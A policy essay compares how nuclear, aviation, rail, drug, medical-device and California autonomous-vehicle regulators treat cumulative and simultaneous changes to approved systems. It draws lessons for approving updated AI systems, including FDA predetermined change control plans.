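Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a crash, and California expects manufacturers to explain how a failing vehicle can move out of active lanes where practical. It was dangerous in this case because the system did not recognise that someone was under the car. The harm came from a combination of circumstances and programmed behaviour, but there is no public evidence that a combination of recent changes caused it.

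California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. It suspended the deployment permit on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation, based on their performance, and that the manufacturer had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. Both grounds also appear in the older wording of the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. For the testing permit, the DMV cited an unreasonable risk to the public and the need for immediate suspension to protect people on the road. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

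The alleged misrepresentation concerned a video of the crash. The DMV said Cruise had shown it footage that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that the employees had not pointed out the dragging.

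The regulator therefore based the suspension partly on how the cars behaved and partly on whether it could trust the company's evidence. A rule that voids an approval only when the system changes would not have addressed either problem.

### California's current permit rules

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must normally test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it without a driver. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case.

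Under California DMV's deployment rules, the manufacturer needs an amended permit before making any of seven changes:

- making the vehicle capable of a different or additional level of automation
- adding or changing the types of road it can use
- raising its maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the permitted speed
- adding or changing the areas where it can operate
- removing a restricted condition, such as fog or snow
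- adding a different make or model of vehicle
- changing the permitted days or hours of operation.

For most light vehicles, the application must include an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of new road tests. The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy commercial ones. The legal blog Inside Global Tech says the requirement is substantial and that manufacturers may have to allow time for it when they plan changes.

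The speed rule protects against cumulative drift because it measures each increase from the speed in the approved permit rather than from the previous speed. Suppose a permit allows 35 mph. The manufacturer could raise the maximum to 45 mph without an amendment, but a second increase of 10 mph would bring it to 55 mph, which is 20 above the permitted speed, so the manufacturer would need approval first.

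The rules are less clear about testing combinations of conditions. The new test miles must cover the whole range of conditions in which the vehicle will operate. If a manufacturer applies to add both motorways and night-time driving, its tests must cover both, but the rules set no minimum mileage for motorways at night.

Software updates are not on the list, so a manufacturer can change how a vehicle detects pedestrians or brakes in an emergency without an amended permit if it makes none of the seven listed changes. The list also would not cover Uber's decisions to delay braking and switch off Volvo's system, or the replacement of radar with cameras on the same model.

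This gap exists because manufacturers must provide updates when necessary to improve safety, and waiting for the DMV to approve each one could leave vehicles on the road with a known fault. Instead, the DMV requires manufacturers to disclose their vehicles' autonomous functions when they apply for a permit, and it can suspend the permit immediately if they deploy undisclosed functions. It can also suspend a permit over misrepresented safety information or an imminent hazard.

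A deployment permit has no expiry date, but the DMV can now restrict one without suspending it. It can reduce the number of vehicles, the area or the hours of operation, or require a person in the vehicle. The manufacturer can submit data on how it has fixed the problem and ask the department to lift the restriction. This allows a more proportionate response than a choice between full permission and none, but the department must first find out that something is wrong.

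### What carries over to other AI systems

The most useful lesson for other AI systems is to record which protections an approval relies on, including people. Suppose the refund agent's approval assumes that an employee checks each payment. If the agent improves and the employee starts approving everything without looking, that protection has weakened even though the procedure is unchanged. Removing a second reviewer would then be riskier than when the employee still checked the payments.

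An approver should also look for old components that now have a new role. A fraud score may be accurate enough to help an employee decide which claims to examine. If the retailer then lets the agent pay any claim with a low score, an error can send money straight to a fraudster. The scoring system hasn't changed, but the approval needs new evidence about it, just as the MAX's unchanged sensors needed a new assessment.

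The inquiries, like company accounts, do not show how often such changes end badly, because investigators rarely examine a company that removed a similar safeguard and had no accident. Changing an approved product is often acceptable, as the earlier derivatives of the 737 and Tesla's successful retest illustrate.

The engineering methods carry over less easily to language models. MCAS had a known speed of movement and a fixed limit, so engineers could calculate how far it would move the stabilizer before a pilot responded. Volvo could replay a crash with its braking system switched on. A language model has no comparable specification of what it will write for every prompt, and its possible uses are harder to list than a car's roads, speeds and hours. Its developer can still set exact limits in the software around it, such as the largest payment the model can make or the accounts it can reach.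 An approver can check those limits much as an engineer checks a brake, but has to rely on tests of the complete system to judge what the model will do within them.

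## How nuclear, aviation, rail, drug and device rules treat combined changes

The rules for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, drugs and medical devices all let some changes go ahead without a full review. They differ on which version is the baseline, whether simultaneous changes must be judged together, whether earlier small changes count, and who decides if a change needs a new approval.

| Regime | Baseline | Simultaneous changes | Earlier small changes | Who decides |
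|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The plant as it is now | Separately, unless they are linked | Become part of the baseline | Operator, subject to inspection |
| US aircraft | The certified design | Related changes together | Count since the design last had to meet newer rules | Regulator |
| EU railways | The system before the change | No specific rule | Count if recent and not judged significant | Company proposing the change |
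| US drugs | The approved application | Related changes take the strictest category | Usually not | Company, but the regulator can object |
| US medical devices | The most recently cleared version | Separately and together | Count since the last clearance | Manufacturer, subject to inspection |

### Nuclear plants

Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it can withstand a set of accidents. A rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 governs changes to what the report describes. Under the text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if a change affects the technical specifications in its licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

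- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make a new type of accident possible
- make a malfunction with a new kind of result possible
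- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

The operator applies these criteria itself. It must explain in writing why a change needs no amendment, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. NRC inspectors review the operator's decisions using the agency's manual, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021).

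Many changes never reach the eight criteria, because the operator first screens out those that cannot harm a safety function. One screening question in guidelines from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, is whether the change introduces a system interaction that nobody has reviewed. NEI (2000) gives the example of a heat exchanger with no safety role. If the operator increases the heat load on it, the cooling system may have less capacity for equipment that does have a safety role.

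When the NRC revised the rule in the Federal Register (1999), it explained that operators must judge a change against the existing facility, not the one originally licensed, so the baseline shifts as the plant changes. It also defined a "minimal" increase in radiation dose as one that uses no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and keeps the new dose within any lower guideline for that accident.

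In one of the NRC's examples, a change would raise the calculated thyroid dose in a fuel-handling accident from 25 to 65 rem (a unit of radiation dose). The limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75. The operator may add up to 27.5 rem without approval, a tenth of the 275 rem gap between the current dose and the limit. This change would add 40 rem, so it needs approval.

But the operator could reach 65 rem through two unrelated changes. The first could raise the dose from 25 to 50 rem, which is within the allowance. The second could then raise it to 65 rem, an increase of 15 against a new allowance of 25. Neither change would need approval on this criterion, because the operator judges the second against a baseline that already includes the first.

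If an operator used its full allowance every time, each change would close 10% of the remaining gap between the dose and the limit, so the gap after *n* changes would be 0.9ⁿ of the original. Seven changes would close more than half of it. The dose would never reach the limit this way, and a lower guideline would cap it at 75 rem in the fuel-handling example.

The NRC knew that several minimal increases could add up. It proposed that operators report the effect of each change in a way that would help its staff assess the cumulative impact. Many commenters objected that this was burdensome and unnecessary, and the NRC dropped the proposal. It concluded that, given the specific criteria and the existing duty to update the safety report, the remaining problem was too small to justify the work.

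One advantage of a moving baseline is that it protects improvements. If an earlier change had lowered the dose from 65 to 25 rem, an operator that later wanted to return to 65 would need approval, even though the plant had once run safely at that level. Some commenters complained about this.

#### Linked changes

The NRC had a different worry, that if an operator evaluated several changes together, the benefits of one could offset the harm of another and the set might appear to need no approval. Industry commenters wanted to evaluate changes together if they depended on each other, addressed the same problem or formed a single project. The NRC agreed with many of these ideas and left the details to guidance.

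Under the industry's approach, the operator screens each element of a project separately unless the elements are linked, in which case it may judge them together. Elements usually count as linked if they are interdependent, as when modifying one component requires changes to other systems or procedures. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) endorses the industry guidelines. Unlinked changes made at the same time may never be evaluated jointly. This prevents an operator from using one change's benefit to offset an unrelated change's harm, but it may miss an interaction between changes that seemed unrelated.

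Digital upgrades make such interactions more likely. NEI (2020) advises operators to consider the effect of combining the functions of previously separate devices into fewer devices. Functions that used to fail independently could then fail together.

#### Changes to the test itself

The last of the eight criteria covers a change to the system combined with a change to the way its owner evaluates it. An operator could adopt a more lenient method of analysis, record the better results in its safety report, and then modify the plant. The modification may appear acceptable only because of the more lenient method. The NRC gave this reasoning for treating changes to methods as changes to the facility.

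In one example, an operator wants to raise a value used to calculate how pipes respond to an earthquake. The pipes stay the same, but the calculated stress on them falls. The operator needs approval for this change unless the NRC has already approved a method that uses the new value and the operator adopts that method in full. An operator can also change a method without approval if the results are more conservative or essentially the same.

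AI developers can make the same pair of changes. If the retailer replaced its fraud tests with easier ones and then fine-tuned the refund agent, the new model might score better than the approved one while letting more fraud through. An approval that covers only changes to the model would not cover the switch to easier tests. The approval should also name the tests, the scoring method and, if an AI model does the scoring, that model's version.

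### Medical devices

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how manufacturers should decide whether a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and therefore needs a new 510(k) clearance. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on a binding regulation.

The manufacturer should assess simultaneous changes "separately, as well as in aggregate". Each time, it should compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version, not with a later modified version. It should apply for a new clearance once the cumulative effect of the changes reaches the threshold, even if no single change would have been enough. If the changes affect labels or hardware too, the manufacturer also uses a companion guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). A new application is likely necessary if either guidance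 indicates that one is needed.

For each software change, the manufacturer works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only restore the device to its cleared specifications?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or modified control to prevent such harm?
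4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly associated with the intended use?

Usually, the manufacturer only has to document the change if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, and must apply to FDA if the answer to either of the other questions is yes. In one of FDA's examples, a company adds a new measurement to a cleared monitor of electrical activity in the brain. The company has to submit the change because an error in calculating the measurement could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the cleared device guards against that error.

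If the initial assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit it for review even if the routine tests go well. If the assessment finds no such effect but the tests produce unexpected results, the manufacturer should reconsider the assessment. Requiring review despite good test results is useful when a combination of changes might cause harm that the routine tests do not measure.

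A manufacturer may release the minor changes in a bundle immediately if it can make them without the change that needs clearance. The application for that change should still describe any other changes since the last clearance that would have been included in the device's first application. FDA then reviews the device as it will be, rather than one change to an outdated version.

#### Drift between clearances

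Each clearance resets the baseline, and critics say that devices drift over many clearances. The device that FDA uses for comparison, the *predicate*, may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. The 2017 guidance covers only whether to apply for clearance, not what FDA compares once it receives an application, so it does not address this.

The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which the company recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades. FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial, and each device's similarity to the one before it was little evidence that the last was safe.

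A US Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process was not designed to determine whether devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. FDA disagreed and kept it. The implant case shows that a fixed baseline prevents drift only until it is changed, and that a regulator should check the device's safety in its own right when setting a new one. A long chain does not prove that a device is unsafe, and one implant cannot show how often chains lead to harm.

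### One bundle under two rules

The refund agent can illustrate how much the nuclear and device rules differ, although neither applies to it. Suppose its approval allows at most 300 wrongful payments per million refunds, and it made 25 per million in approval tests. Over a year, the retailer gives the agent a memory of past customers, rewrites its prompt and compresses the model, and each change adds 20 wrongful payments per million.

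The nuclear rule allows each change to use up to 10% of the remaining gap to the limit. FDA has no such number, so suppose an increase counts as significant if it brings the value more than 27.5 above that of the cleared version. This is also 10% of the original gap, so any difference in outcome comes from the baseline.

| Change | Rate afterwards | Increase over previous version | Nuclear allowance | Increase over approved version |
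|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 45 | 20 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Prompt | 65 | 20 | 25.5 | 40 |
| Compression | 85 | 20 | 23.5 | 60 |

Under the nuclear rule, the retailer can make all three changes without approval, and the rate more than triples. Under the device rule, the retailer has to apply before changing the prompt, because the total increase would be 40. If the regulator approved that version, 65 would become the new baseline, and the retailer could compress the model without applying again.

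The outcomes also differ if the retailer makes all three changes at once. Under the device rule, it has to assess the total increase of 60 and apply for approval. Under the nuclear rule, it can evaluate the changes together if they are linked, and it then has to apply because of the total. If they are not linked and it evaluates each one against the approved version, each adds only 20 and passes.

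Suppose one change adds 40 wrongful payments and another, a better identity check, removes 30. Under the device rule, the first change alone requires an application. Under the nuclear rule, a retailer that can show the two are linked may count the net increase of 10 and proceed. That may be reasonable if the identity check is permanent. If someone later switches it off, the increase becomes 40, which no regulator has reviewed.

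Neither baseline is sufficient by itself, as in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. Either one can reveal an interaction with earlier changes if the retailer tests the complete system with those changes in place.

### Aircraft

When a company changes a certified aircraft design, the US changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, requires by default that the change and the areas it affects meet current safety rules. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the company may meet older rules instead.

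The FAA has to consider each change in the context of all previous relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The last condition is particularly useful for AI because it depends on the reasoning behind the approval instead of the size of the change.

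The FAA's advisory circular on the rule explains how to group changes. Suppose a manufacturer lengthens an aircraft's fuselage to carry more passengers. The longer aircraft is heavier, so it needs more thrust. These changes are related, so the manufacturer and the FAA consider them together. New cockpit electronics fitted at the same time may be unrelated, because the aircraft does not need them to carry more people.

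Under the circular, if a manufacturer raises an aircraft's weight several times, the FAA also adds up the increases since the aircraft last had to meet newer rules in that area. As with medical devices, the total resets after a fuller review. But as the 737 MAX showed, a company can follow the rule and still fail to assess how a change affects the whole aircraft.

Other companies can also modify an aircraft if they obtain a *supplemental type certificate*, an approval for a change to someone else's design. Several companies may modify the same aircraft, each under its own certificate. Under the FAA's standard certificate wording, the installer must determine whether a modification is compatible with those already on the aircraft. The installer is the first party certain to know the full combination, but may know much less about each modification than the company that designed it.

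In 1998, for example, a fire brought down a Swissair MD-11 off Nova Scotia and killed all 229 people on board. The airline had installed an entertainment system under a supplemental certificate. Canadian investigators found that the system stayed on when the crew used the switch meant to cut power to the cabin. The certification project had not made the system compatible with the aircraft's emergency procedures.

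The investigators could not determine whether the entertainment system's wiring started the fire. They found that the fire spread through insulation that met the flammability standards of the time. The crash is therefore good evidence that a modification can undermine an existing safeguard, but weaker evidence that this incompatibility caused the deaths.

AI has a similar division of labour. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify another company's model. These companies may lack the access or information to identify the risks of their changes, while the original developer cannot predict every modification. Williams and colleagues recommend requiring original developers to reduce the risks of later modifications, and regulating the modifying companies only if they could still raise the risk to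 an unacceptable level. A compatibility check like the installer's would add an assessment of the particular combination a customer will use.

### Railways

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a railway company or other body that proposes a change first considers whether the change affects safety. If it does, and no national rule defines what counts as significant, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether it is significant. The proposer considers the worst credible consequence of a failure, how novel and complex the change is, and whether the proposer could monitor or reverse it.

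The last criterion, *additionality*, requires the proposer to take into account all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it did not judge significant. A railway that has made four small changes to a signalling system therefore cannot consider the fifth in isolation. If it judges the fifth significant, it must carry out a formal risk management process, and an independent body assesses how it applied that process.

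This is the most direct rule against cumulative drift in the five regimes, but it leaves a lot to judgement because the Regulation does not define "recent" or set a threshold for the total. Two railways could make the same changes and reach different conclusions, and each would only have to document its reasons. Reversibility is a useful addition because a company can usually correct a mistaken decision about a change it can undo.

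### Drugs

US drug companies sort changes to an approved product or its manufacture into reporting categories. For a major change, the company needs FDA's approval before it distributes the changed product. For a moderate change, it notifies FDA and either waits 30 days or, in some cases, proceeds immediately. It reports minor changes once a year.

Under FDA's 2004 guidance on changes to approved drugs, a company that makes several related changes that fall into different reporting categories should report them all under the strictest one. For example, if it moves production to another site, which is a moderate change, and also makes a major change to the production process, it has to wait for approval of both.

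However, a bundle's category is never higher than its strictest member's. Two related minor changes remain minor, even if they interact. The rule works well when one change is clearly more dangerous than the others, but it would miss a case like the refund agent, whose fine-tuning and new tools each kept it within its limit but together exceeded that limit fivefold. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to put some bundles in a higher category than any of their parts.

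FDA did something close to this for the inactive ingredients of ordinary tablets and capsules. Under guidance from 1995, the company measures changes from the approved composition, not from a version that already includes earlier small changes. In the mildest category, changes to all the inactive ingredients may total no more than 5% of the formulation. This one limit controls both drift and simultaneous changes. It is possible because the ingredients can all be measured by weight, whereas changes to a model, a prompt and a permission have no common unit.

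Even a full review can miss a harmful combination. In 2018, companies in many countries recalled the blood-pressure drug valsartan after tests found NDMA, a probable carcinogen. A Chinese manufacturer had introduced a new production process years earlier. Traces of a compound from one of its solvents could react with a chemical used in a later step to form NDMA. FDA said that neither regulators nor industry had fully understood how this could happen. Standard purity tests did not cover NDMA, so a stricter reporting category might not have helped.

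### Leaving the decision to the operator

In four of the five regimes, the company decides first whether a change needs review. This makes sense because a plant or software product changes constantly, and the company knows it better than a regulator does. If a regulator had to approve every change, its staff would spend most of their time on trivial ones, and useful repairs would have to wait.

Before 1999, the NRC required nuclear operators to seek approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident, however slightly. The NRC said a strict reading of this rule placed a significant burden on the industry "with no clear safety benefits". It judged that minimal increases would not affect the basis for its licensing decisions, because its design requirements and dose limits were already very cautious. The FDA must by law request only the information it needs. It relies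 partly on manufacturers' quality systems, whose records its investigators can inspect.

The main argument against letting companies classify their own changes is that they benefit from calling a change minor. Even an honest company may interpret a vague threshold differently from its regulator. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997), written by the NRC's acting executive director for operations, proposed guidance for areas where the industry's practice differed from what NRC staff expected. This disagreement arose even though the industry had few operators, detailed safety reports and resident inspectors.

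A regulator may also fail to notice a wrong decision. The summaries nuclear operators send the NRC cover changes they evaluated against the eight criteria, not those they screened out earlier. Inspectors can examine screening decisions at the plant, but only a sample of them. An interaction between two changes that both seemed too minor to evaluate would be especially hard to find.

The steam generator replacement at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, shows both the problem and its limits. The operator, Southern California Edison, installed new generators that differed from the old ones in several ways, including the number of tubes and their support structures. It concluded under 10 CFR 50.59 that the new design did not need a licence amendment, although it obtained amendments for some related technical specifications. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after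 less than a year of operation. Inspections found unusual wear in many other tubes, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013.

The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in the operator's evaluation. In a licence review, more experts would have examined the design, but they might not have prevented the failure. The manufacturer's computer model underestimated the speed of the steam and water around the generators' tubes, and reviewers might have accepted its results. The case is stronger evidence against relying on occasional inspections than against letting operators decide.

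In July 2026, the NRC proposed giving operators more discretion. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that operators could use quantitative risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also make some changes to evaluation methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopted an acceptable programme for validating methods and measuring their uncertainty. Numerical estimates could make the threshold less vague and cumulative increases easier to add up. But if operators could change both the plant and the method for evaluating it, the quality of the validation programme would become much more important.

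AI developers have a similar case for discretion, because they change their systems far more often than a nuclear operator changes a plant, but they have a weaker basis for using it. A nuclear operator judges each change against a detailed description of the plant, a list of possible accidents and a set of fixed limits, all of which the regulator has already reviewed. Without an equivalent document, an AI developer has no agreed baseline for calling a change minor, and an inspector has little to check that judgement against. An approver could therefore allow more changes without review to the parts of a system that have fixed limits and an approved test, such as the refund agent's payment cap, and fewer to the model's behaviour.

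## Medical AI: changes approved in advance

Under US device law, a manufacturer can describe future changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which FDA reviews together with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. This is a compromise between requiring a new application for every significant change and leaving the decision to the company.

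Approving changes in advance is attractive because manufacturers file so many applications to change approved devices. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,678 devices that FDA had approved by the end of 2024 through premarket approval, its strictest route. Manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplements for later changes to these devices, an average of about 32 each.

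### What a plan contains

FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement, as long as the device's intended use stays the same.

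FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not binding, divides a plan for an AI device into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
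- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data, accepting images from other makes of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves.

If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and abandon the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Manufacturers could abuse this exception, because each repeated test gives a bad update another chance to pass.

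A change that is not in the plan falls under the ordinary rules, including the 2017 guidance on software changes. A change that is in the plan but departs from the protocol will usually need a new application. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. It must submit a new application even though the plan listed the retraining. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure.

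When a manufacturer makes an unplanned change, it should also check whether the change affects the risk controls in the plan. Even a change too minor to need an application could undermine an assumption behind a planned change.

### What FDA says about combined changes

FDA's recommendations for the impact assessment begin with a comparison of each change, made individually, with the unmodified device. Two further items concern combinations:

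- "Discuss how the implementation of one modification impacts the implementation of another"
- "Describe the cumulative impact of implementing all modifications"

The FDA wants the manufacturer to show that the combined changes are "unlikely to introduce additional, unmitigated risks". But the manufacturer writes this assessment before making the changes, so it can only predict their joint effect. It measures that effect later, under the modification protocol. Where applicable, the manufacturer should plan to test the entire device after each change and "in aggregate for the planned modifications".

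These tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. In FDA's example of a patient monitor, a retrained version's sensitivity may fall below the original device's by no more than a fixed margin. Comparing with the original limits bio-creep, the gradual decline that can build up when each version is slightly worse than the one before, while comparing with the last version protects earlier improvements.

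FDA's list for the impact assessment covers only the original version, each change alone, and all the changes together. For a plan with two changes, that covers every possible version. With three changes, it covers five of eight, and with six, eight of 64. A hospital that declines an update could end up with a version the assessment doesn't cover.

### A plan for retraining and new X-ray machines

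Another of FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes, and to make the device compatible with more X-ray machines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retrained model must detect at least 88% of misplaced tubes on the existing machines. On a new machine, the device's detection rate must be within five percentage points of its rate on the existing ones. The manufacturer retrains the model only on images from the existing machines.

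| Model | Existing machines | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 83% |
| Retrained | 90% | 80% |

The retrained model passes on the existing machines, and the original model passes on the new machine. But the retrained model fails on the new machine, because its rate there is ten points lower than on the existing machines. That rate is also lower than the original model's rate on the new machine.

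The plan prevents this only if the manufacturer tests the new machine again with the retrained model. FDA's example does not specify which model to use for that test, although FDA's general advice on testing changes in aggregate suggests using the retrained one.

Such tests can be expensive. Estimating a detection rate of 85% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 200 X-rays that show a misplaced tube. If one X-ray in 20 shows one, the manufacturer needs about 4,000 X-rays from each machine, and more to show that two machines perform alike. It can reuse the images after each retraining, but then has to keep its developers from learning too much about the test set.

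The plan would cover some combinations and not others:

| Changes in force together | Does the plan cover them? |
|---|---|
| Retrained model and a new make of X-ray machine | Yes, if the combination meets the criteria |
| The same changes, but with a different method of establishing the correct answers | No, because the manufacturer has not followed the protocol |
| Retrained model and images from a CT scanner | No, because the plan lists only X-ray machines |
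| Retrained model that also detects collapsed lungs | No, because the plan does not list this function |

The last case comes from FDA's example. The new function is as accurate as the original one, but the manufacturer still has to apply.

### The baseline for later devices

A manufacturer seeking 510(k) clearance may compare its device with one that has a predetermined change control plan. Section 515C requires the comparison to use the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes were made under the plan. FDA has reviewed the test results for that version, but only the method of producing and testing later ones.

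Without this rule, small losses could pass from one company's device to the next. Suppose a plan allows a device's sensitivity to fall from 90% to 88% in exchange for fewer false alarms, and FDA would accept a competitor whose sensitivity is two points lower than that of its comparison device. The competitor would need a sensitivity of only 86% if compared with the updated version, but 88% if compared with the original. The rule's drawback is that if updates instead raised the first device's sensitivity to 95%, the competitor would still need only 88%.

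An updated version can become a comparison device once FDA clears it in a later application. FDA does not intend to re-review the planned changes at that point, but the manufacturer should summarise them so the agency understands the device's current performance. Test results for the complete device would be more useful than a list of changes that each passed.

### Devices that keep learning

The FDA will also consider plans for devices that retrain and update themselves without a person approving each update. It suggests that manufacturers define limits on what these updates can change, and it asks whether there will be criteria for returning a device to an earlier version.

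Updates can be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals. In FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model to suit patients with a particular condition at different sites. Each hospital could eventually have its own model, so FDA would in effect have approved a training process. The experiments on repeated training runs showed that a process with good average results can still produce some bad models. The manufacturer would therefore have to test each hospital's version, and a small hospital may have too few patients for a reliable test.

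### The record so far

Few AI devices had plans in the first years. Carvalho and colleagues found that 15 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had a plan. They count 53 devices of all kinds with plans. FDA wrote in December 2024 that most of the applications with plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning, so the count of 15 may be too low, unless FDA was referring only to AI devices. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency reissued its final guidance on the plans in August 2025.

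Outsiders have little information to judge the quality of these plans. FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. They also keep the records of completed changes and failed tests in their own quality systems. Without those records, researchers cannot tell how often planned changes fail or whether manufacturers test them in combination.

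Recall data provide indirect evidence. In guidance from 2002, FDA reported that software faults had caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls it analysed from 1992 to 1998. In 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the fault by changing the software after its initial release. The figures are a good reason to test updates thoroughly, but they are old, concern conventional software and do not show what share of updates caused a recall.

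In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study does not show how many recalls followed an update, so it cannot show whether plans make updates safer.

### FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

Planning changes is harder when a device relies on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model often supplied by another company. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather views on such devices. The paper proposes no policy changes, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

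FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured" rather than the foundation model alone, according to a passage quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). This is close to approving a configured system. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, safeguards and methods of retrieving information among the components that may change. The manufacturer might only have to record some changes, but might need FDA's authorisation before making others. Predetermined plans are one option for changes the manufacturer can anticipate.

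A plan is less useful if the supplier updates the foundation model without warning. FDA asks how manufacturers could detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, possibly including a commitment to announce updates. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, has proposed rerunning a performance test every night, which could quickly reveal an unannounced update, but only if the update affected something the test measures.

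FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a study before release covers only one version and one group of patients. Monitoring can cover later changes, including unplanned combinations, but it may reveal a dangerous combination only after patients have been exposed to it. Lenz (2026) says in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in practice, although its earlier guidance allowed it. The paper attracted more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

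### Approving a method for reading biopsies

Regulators can also approve an AI method that produces evidence about other products. In March 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified an AI-based method for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. FDA qualified the same tool for MASH trials in December 2025.

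The tool's stated use includes an expert pathologist who checks its readings. EMA concluded that one pathologist working this way can assess the disease with less variability than the usual panel of three. This adds an AI tool to the usual method and removes two human readers, and EMA had evidence about the two changes together. That evidence would no longer match the use if a drug company also removed the remaining pathologist, or if a hospital used the tool to diagnose patients.

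EMA qualified a locked version of the model, so the developer cannot modify it under the qualification. The agency encourages the developer to improve the model, but a major change may require a new qualification. Locking is particularly valuable in a drug trial because researchers compare biopsies taken before and after treatment. If an update halfway through the trial lowered the model's scores, patients could appear to improve when only the scoring had changed. Comparing them with a placebo group would help only if the update affected both groups' scores equally.

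### Changes that nobody foresaw

Critics of approving changes in advance can object that a plan covers only what its author foresaw. Defenders can reply that any other change goes back to ordinary review. That answer works well for a change plainly outside the plan, such as adding a function to detect collapsed lungs, because FDA has not approved the change in advance and the manufacturer knows it has to assess it.

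Advance approval works less well when a planned change has an unexpected effect. In FDA's patient-monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model to detect when a patient becomes unstable, then notices that it can also predict instability. The manufacturer must submit a new application to advertise this ability. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to look for new benefits, but less reason to look for new kinds of error. If the retrained model became worse at something the protocol did not test, it could meet every criterion without triggering another review.

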